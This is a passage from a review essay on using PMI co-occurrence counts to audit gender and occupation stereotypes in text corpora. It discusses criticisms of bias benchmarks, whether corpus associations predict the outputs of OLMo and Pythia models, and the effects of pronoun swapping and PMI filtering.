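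Another way to separate stereotypes from employment is to measure both. Chen, Zhan and colleagues compared their stories with labour statistics and with a 2003 survey that asked people how male or female they considered each occupation. All ten models produced more women than either source would predict. Yet every model's ranking of jobs from most male to most female matched the survey better than it matched employment. For Gemma 2 27B, for example, the rank correlation was 0.72 with the survey and 0.62 with employment. The gap is modest and the two sources overlap, but a claim about stereotypes needs this kind of evidence. A corpus audit could make the same comparison with PMI scores, especially for jobs where public perception and employment differ.

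### Criticism of the measure and replies

In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) ask whether the bias tests StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Winogender measure what they are supposed to. They found that such datasets often don't state clearly what counts as a stereotype or how the test sentences capture it, and without those definitions even a precise score is of little use.

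Their study is about tests for models, but the criticism applies to PMI audits too. PMI measures association, which is all that stereotype leakage means. An auditor who takes that association to show a harmful belief, an exaggeration or a shortage of women needs further evidence for that claim.

Defenders of simple counts reply that the alternatives have the same problem and are harder to inspect. In the film subtitles, "evil" is more strongly associated with male words by PMI but with female words by an embedding-based score. An auditor can find and read the sentences behind the PMI score, but the embedding score also depends on indirect links through other words, which are much harder to trace.

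Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, examined similarity scores, which compare all the words that appear near "nurse" with all the words that appear near "she". Much of the association of "nurse" with women came from words that appear near both, such as "midwife" and "matron", which are about hospitals and schools as well as gender. Direct co-occurrence leaves such words out.

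They also compared the methods on Wikipedia, using employment figures for 96 occupations. Direct scores from positive PMI had a rank correlation of 0.64 with women's share of the jobs, compared with 0.59 for skip-gram similarity and 0.39 for GloVe similarity. On a list of 40 occupations, GloVe similarity was slightly ahead of positive PMI (0.60 against 0.59). The best results on both lists came from direct associations they reconstructed from skip-gram embeddings, which smooth out some of the noise in raw counts.

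This defence is limited because it assumes, as Rekabsaz and colleagues state openly, that gender differences in the text reflect those in the real world. Under that assumption, a higher correlation means a better measure. But if a corpus exaggerated stereotypes or introduced new ones, a measure that detected this perfectly could score worse on their test than one that missed it.

Recent work has found similar problems in tests of language models. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) has models choose between a stereotype and its opposite ten times, and scores how far the choices depart from an even split. A model scores 1 if it chooses the stereotype all ten times or its opposite all ten times, and a model that chose at random would score 0.25 on average. The paper therefore describes its score as a measure of how concentrated the choices are, not of their direction or whether they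 cause harm. Averages of absolute PMI values should be described with the same limits.

Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, found that a common test, which compares the probability a model assigns to the same statement about two groups, can give contradictory results. Llama 3.1 8B scored "are good at math" higher after "Girls" than after "Boys" (−2.82 against −3.15), which looks like a bias in favour of girls. But it also scored "are bad at math" higher after "Girls" (−2.78 against −3.26). Across nine model configurations and four languages, 17% to 30% of stereotypes produced contradictions like this.

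As a remedy, Stepanova and colleagues subtract one comparison from the other. Boys score 0.33 lower than girls for "good at math" and 0.48 lower for "bad at math", so relative to girls, the model associates boys more with being good at math than bad at it, by 0.15. They also propose a version based on mutual information, which is easier to average over many stereotypes.

A corpus audit can borrow the idea by scoring opposites together. Suppose "rational" has a difference score of −0.80 in a collection of philosophy essays, and "irrational" scores −0.70. Most of the lean towards men then comes from essays about men that discuss rationality, and only the remaining −0.10 suggests that the writers consider men more rational than women.

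## Whether corpus associations predict what language models do

Auditors count pronouns near job words partly because they expect a model to learn the associations in its training text. If it does, jobs associated with female pronouns in the text should also be associated with them in the model's output, and editing the text should change the output. Studies support both predictions, but models also favor one gender in ways that the counts don't explain.

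### Correlations between counts and output

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared the first 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with Dolma, the open corpus used to train it. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted gendered words in the sentences that mentioned the job. They then had the model continue openings such as "On a typical day, the carpenter" and kept only the responses whose gendered words were all male or all female.

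In Dolma, only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The share of female words around a job in Dolma correlated strongly with the share of female responses the model gave for that job, whatever the prompt or sampling settings. Within one corpus, the share of female words ranks jobs in the same order as the PMI difference score, so PMI should have a similar relationship with the model's responses.

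The imbalance was also larger in the model's responses than in Dolma. On average, a job was 25 percentage points from an even gender split in Dolma and 35 points in the responses. Some of this difference may come from how the pronouns were counted. The Dolma figures include pronouns that refer to bystanders, while discarding responses with both genders removes many of the bystanders from the model's figures.

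Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested PMI itself. They used pairs of sentences from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, such as one that calls people in Italy "lazy" and another that calls them "diligent". For each pair, they subtracted one PMI score from another:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{PMI}}=\mathrm{PMI}(\text{Italy},\text{lazy})-\mathrm{PMI}(\text{Italy},\text{diligent})$$

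Yahia and colleagues took the counts from samples of the models' own training text, using windows of 40 words on either side. They checked whether the model favoured the stereotype more often in pairs with a higher difference, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. They repeated this for many saved versions of OLMo 2 and Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile.

The correlation was not positive before training began, but from step 2,000 onwards it was significantly positive for both models on both tests. It emerged while the models were learning to predict ordinary text, and in OLMo 2 it largely persisted through all later training. The test sentences cover race, religion and nationality as well as gender, and the correlation was positive for most of these categories.

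This is good evidence that PMI captures something models learn, but some correlation is almost inevitable because training teaches a model to predict which words go together. The correlation also doesn't show that the counted pairs caused the preference. A corpus that often pairs "Italy" with "lazy" probably also contains the same stereotype in other words, and the model could have learned it from that other wording.

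### Later training changes the level more than the ranking

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers and then on preferences between answers. Thaler and colleagues tested the first OLMo model at each stage. The table gives the average distance from an even gender split, in percentage points:

| Jobs | Dolma | Base model | After example answers | After preferences |
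|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25 | 35 | 21 | 25 |
| Computing and mathematics | 32 | 37 | 1 | 18 |
| Construction | 37 | 43 | 28 | 23 |
| Healthcare support | 1 | 2 | 25 | 37 |

Dolma has too few women in most jobs and the final model has too many, but both are equally far from an even split. That distance doesn't show the direction of the skew, and neither does an average of absolute PMI scores.

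Counts in the data for these later stages don't fully explain the change. The example answers still had more male than female words near jobs (61% to 39%). Thaler and colleagues suggest that this milder imbalance raised the number of women, but it can't by itself explain why the final model overshoots. They also point out that the preferred answers were less male-skewed than the rejected ones, which may have pushed the model towards women. Part of the change could come from the prompts, since the base model completed unfinished sentences while the later versions answered questions.

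Gadhia and colleagues found a similar shift in OLMo 3. When a prompt left a worker's gender open, the odds that the model wrote about a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after a final stage of reinforcement learning. For a job that the base model split evenly between men and women, odds 3.14 times as high would make 76% of the workers women. The example answers contained 7.7% more female words than male ones overall, but mentions of the 15 jobs in the study mostly leaned male, so someone who audited only those mentions would have predicted a shift toward men.

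The ranking of jobs was much more stable, with carpenters still among the least likely to be women and secretaries among the most likely. This fits Yahia and colleagues' finding that the correlation with PMI survives later training. If training raises the log odds of a woman by the same amount for every job, the model writes about more women, but the order of the jobs stays the same. PMI difference scores also leave out the overall balance between the genders, so they are better suited to predicting which jobs lean female than how many women a model will write about.

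### Sentences without gender-linked words

Belem and colleagues approached the question from the other side. If a model's gender preferences come from words with skewed PMI scores, they should disappear in sentences that contain no such words. Their test, UnStereoEval, uses difference scores computed from the Pile with windows of ten words. A sentence passes the filter if even its most lopsided word is within a threshold η:

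$$\max_{w\in\text{sentence}}\left|\mathrm{PMI}(\text{she},w)-\mathrm{PMI}(\text{he},w)\right|\le\eta$$

To get enough sentences, they picked 500 words with scores between −0.263 and 0.263 and had ChatGPT write short sentences that combined each word with "he" or "she". They made a version of each sentence for the other gender, removed unnatural pairs and applied the filter. One of the remaining pairs is "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". They also applied the filter to WinoBias and Winogender.

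A model counts as neutral on a pair if it gives neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. Belem and colleagues tested 28 models, seven of which were Pythia versions trained on text with duplicates removed. These are the results for the other 21, with a threshold of 0.65:

| Test | Pairs before filter | Pairs after filter | Neutral before filter | Change after filter, in points |
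|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sentences of up to five words | 4,404 | 3,701 | 9% to 40% | −0.2 to +1.3 |
| WinoBias | 1,586 | 409 | 9% to 27% | −5.0 to +6.2 |
| Winogender | 240 | 107 | 8% to 33% | −5.5 to +11.8 |

Even after filtering, every model preferred one gender in more than half of the pairs. Larger models were not consistently more neutral, and removing duplicates from the training text had no consistent effect. Belem and colleagues conclude that gender-linked words in a sentence can't be the only source of bias.

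That conclusion is reasonable, but the low scores are weaker evidence against corpus counts than they seem. A word with a difference score of zero still follows the corpus's overall split, which in the 2021 Wikipedia was 3.36 uses of "he" for every "she". A model that reproduced that ratio would exceed the limit of 1.65 and fail on every pair, even though its bias towards men came directly from the counts.

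An overall surplus of "he" could explain why every model strongly preferred male versions in the filtered WinoBias and Winogender sentences, but not the results on the new short sentences. There, Pythia 12B preferred the female version more often than the male one by 21 percentage points, and OLMo 7B by 48 points, while OPT 6.7B, which was partly trained on the Pile, preferred the male version by 51 points. Something other than direct pronoun counts must be shaping these preferences, but Belem and colleagues found no obvious pattern in the sentences to show what it is.

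The filter also lets some associations through. If the scores are in natural logs, a threshold of 0.65 allows a word to be up to 1.9 times as common around one pronoun as around the other, and several weak associations in a sentence can add up. The filter missed the name in "Brad is known for his creativity", but a separate check for unnatural sentences removed that sentence. Still, six people who read samples of the final sentences judged an average of 97% of them neutral.

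For 19 of the 21 models, the share of neutral pairs in Winogender rose after filtering. All the models were tested on the same 107 pairs, so the rise could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if gender-linked words cause part of the bias.

The newest models tested, such as Mixtral and the first OLMo, are from around the start of 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The later work on OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 addresses different questions and doesn't replicate the test.

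### Gender cues in the prompt

Unlike Belem and colleagues, who removed gender-linked words from the test sentences, Chen and colleagues included them in *Guilt by Association*. Their 1,160 prompts cover 124 gendered concepts and 21 neutral ones, each with a matched control. They asked nine models for a person's gender. They also measured how likely four base models were to continue a sentence such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" with a female word like "She" or a male one like "He".

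They took the log of the ratio between the two probabilities and subtracted the same figure for a control sentence, such as "Someone was walking down the street". For male-associated concepts they reversed the sign, so a positive result always means a shift towards the stereotype:

| Model | Share of the shift that remains when the concept is merely nearby | Shift when nearby | Shift when the person engages with it |
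|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 92% | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88% | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63% | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Average | 81% | 0.66 | 0.81 |

In natural logs, a shift of 0.66 nearly doubles the odds of the stereotyped pronoun.

This result partly supports using plain co-occurrence counts. Counting pronouns that refer to people other than the engineer distorts an audit of how a text portrays engineers, but it may help predict a model's behaviour.

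Chen and colleagues checked their labels against GloVe word embeddings, which are built from co-occurrence counts, and the two matched on gender for all 124 concepts. They didn't count words in a training corpus, so they haven't tested PMI directly. A useful next step would be to compute each concept's PMI difference score in an open corpus and see whether higher scores go with larger shifts.

In German, job associations seem to matter less. Mewes and colleagues introduced a worker with a pronoun, added up to five sentences about someone else, and tested whether seven models could pick the right pronoun for the worker. German marks gender on the article and usually on the noun, so "die Tierärztin" can only be a female vet. The models were right 66.5% of the time for "er" ("he") and 63.2% for "sie" ("she"). The difference is not significant, but seven models are too few to rule out a modest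 one.

Mewes and colleagues also ranked 60 occupations by how often the models wrongly gave them masculine or feminine pronouns. If a general association between a job and a gender caused these errors, a model's ranking for "er" should resemble its ranking for "ihn" ("him"). The rankings did not correlate significantly across grammatical cases, and most models agreed only weakly with each other. Some of the errors went against familiar stereotypes, such as using "ihn" for hairdressers and "sie" for stockbrokers.

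Repeating the other person's pronoun accounted for between 57% and 95% of the errors, depending on the model and the number of added sentences. The immediate context therefore mattered more than the job. The study didn't examine any training text, so it can't show whether German corpora have weaker associations or the models rely on them less when the grammar already gives the answer.

### Changing the text and retraining

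To find out whether co-occurrences cause bias, researchers have to change them and retrain the model. Nadkarni and colleagues swapped pronouns in the text used for only 500 training steps of the smaller OLMo 2 model and 150 of the larger one. They ran each version three times because retraining on identical text gave slightly different results. They compared the results with models retrained on the unedited text and found that both models became less biased. Biderman and colleagues reported a similar effect in 2023 after swapping pronouns late in Pythia's training.

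Swapping every stereotypical pronoun reverses the association instead of balancing it, so the experiment does not show how well a milder edit would work. Nadkarni and colleagues also tested the models immediately after the edited stretch, so the effect might fade as training continues on ordinary text.

A parallel experiment on facts suggests how much a model can learn without direct co-occurrence. Nadkarni and colleagues looked for facts that a model had just learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and repeated that stretch of training with some documents replaced:

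| Documents replaced | Share of the text | Effect on the new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Those that mention both names | 0.5% to 4.7% | Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above a simple baseline |
| Those that mention either name | 17% to 44% | The model did not learn them |

The baseline always guesses the most common answer for that kind of fact. The models evidently learned much about "Paris" and "France" from documents that mention only one of them, or from earlier text. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that a model may connect two names through a chain of other facts. Gender associations could form this way too, but this experiment didn't test that.

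Changing the sources of training text has less predictable effects. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training data. Removing Reddit from one corpus moved the gender scores on both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs closer to 50%, which indicates no preference for stereotypes, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. Keeping only the top tenth of documents ranked by a quality classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another.

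Some of these changes may be noise. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten smaller models that differed only in their random starting point and data order. The models' CrowS-Pairs scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 points, so two such models would typically differ by about 1.7 points. If the larger models vary as much, a drop of 1.85 points could easily be due to chance.

### Adding counter-stereotypical examples or filtering by PMI

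Zhang and colleagues' survey advises dataset makers to add counter-stereotypical examples or to filter by PMI. Either method can remove every association from a table of counts. In the four-word example, an editor could delete sentences until each term has the overall split of 60% "he" and 40% "she", or could add sentences until it does:

| Term | Original: he / she | After filtering: he / she | After adding: he / she |
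|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 270 / 30 | 45 / 30 | 270 / 180 |
| manager | 240 / 160 | 240 / 160 | 240 / 160 |
| nurse | 30 / 120 | 30 / 20 | 180 / 120 |
| teacher | 60 / 90 | 60 / 40 | 135 / 90 |
| Total | 600 / 400 | 375 / 250 | 825 / 550 |

Every PMI score is now zero, so the mutual information is too. Filtering deletes 375 co-occurrences, and the other method adds 375. But "he" still outnumbers "she" by three to two, so a model could learn to prefer "he" for every job. To prevent that, the editor would also have to balance the pronoun totals.

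Adding or swapping text is the better supported of the two methods. Swapping pronouns reduced bias in Nadkarni and colleagues' experiment, and Zhao and colleagues nearly eliminated the gap in their coreference system, partly by using a gender-swapped copy of the training text.

Filtering discards more text. In the example, it deletes three-quarters of the co-occurrences with "engineer" and 100 of the 120 between "nurse" and "she", so most of the female nurses disappear from the text. Belem and colleagues' filter kept only 26% of WinoBias and 45% of Winogender. Those tests contain many stereotyped jobs, so ordinary text should lose less. A filter based on PMI will also delete many sentences because they contain rare words that have extreme scores by chance.

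Neither method removes indirect associations. If a corpus often pairs "she" with "recipe" and "recipe" with "chef", a model could link "she" with "chef" even if the two words never appear together. A count of pronouns near jobs would miss this link. It would also miss "Maria is a nurse", which has a female name but no pronoun.

*Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* (2025) tests sentences in which a job, an object and a verb can each suggest a gender, such as one about a chef, a recipe and the person who crafted it. Replacing the job with "someone" reduced the models' measured bias but changed its direction. The job was therefore the main cue, but the other words also had gender associations, and an editor who balanced only the occupations would not remove them.

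Even a large amount of text without gendered pronouns may not undo the gender associations a model has already learned. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) compares Llama 2 with Latxa, a version of Llama 2 trained further on Basque. Latxa's job recommendations were up to four times as far from an even gender distribution as Llama 2's, contrary to the paper's hypothesis that they would be less gendered because Basque has no grammatical gender. However, the prompts were in English and Latxa began as a mostly English model, so its original training may be responsible. Prompting it in Basque would help show whether the associations carry over to that language.
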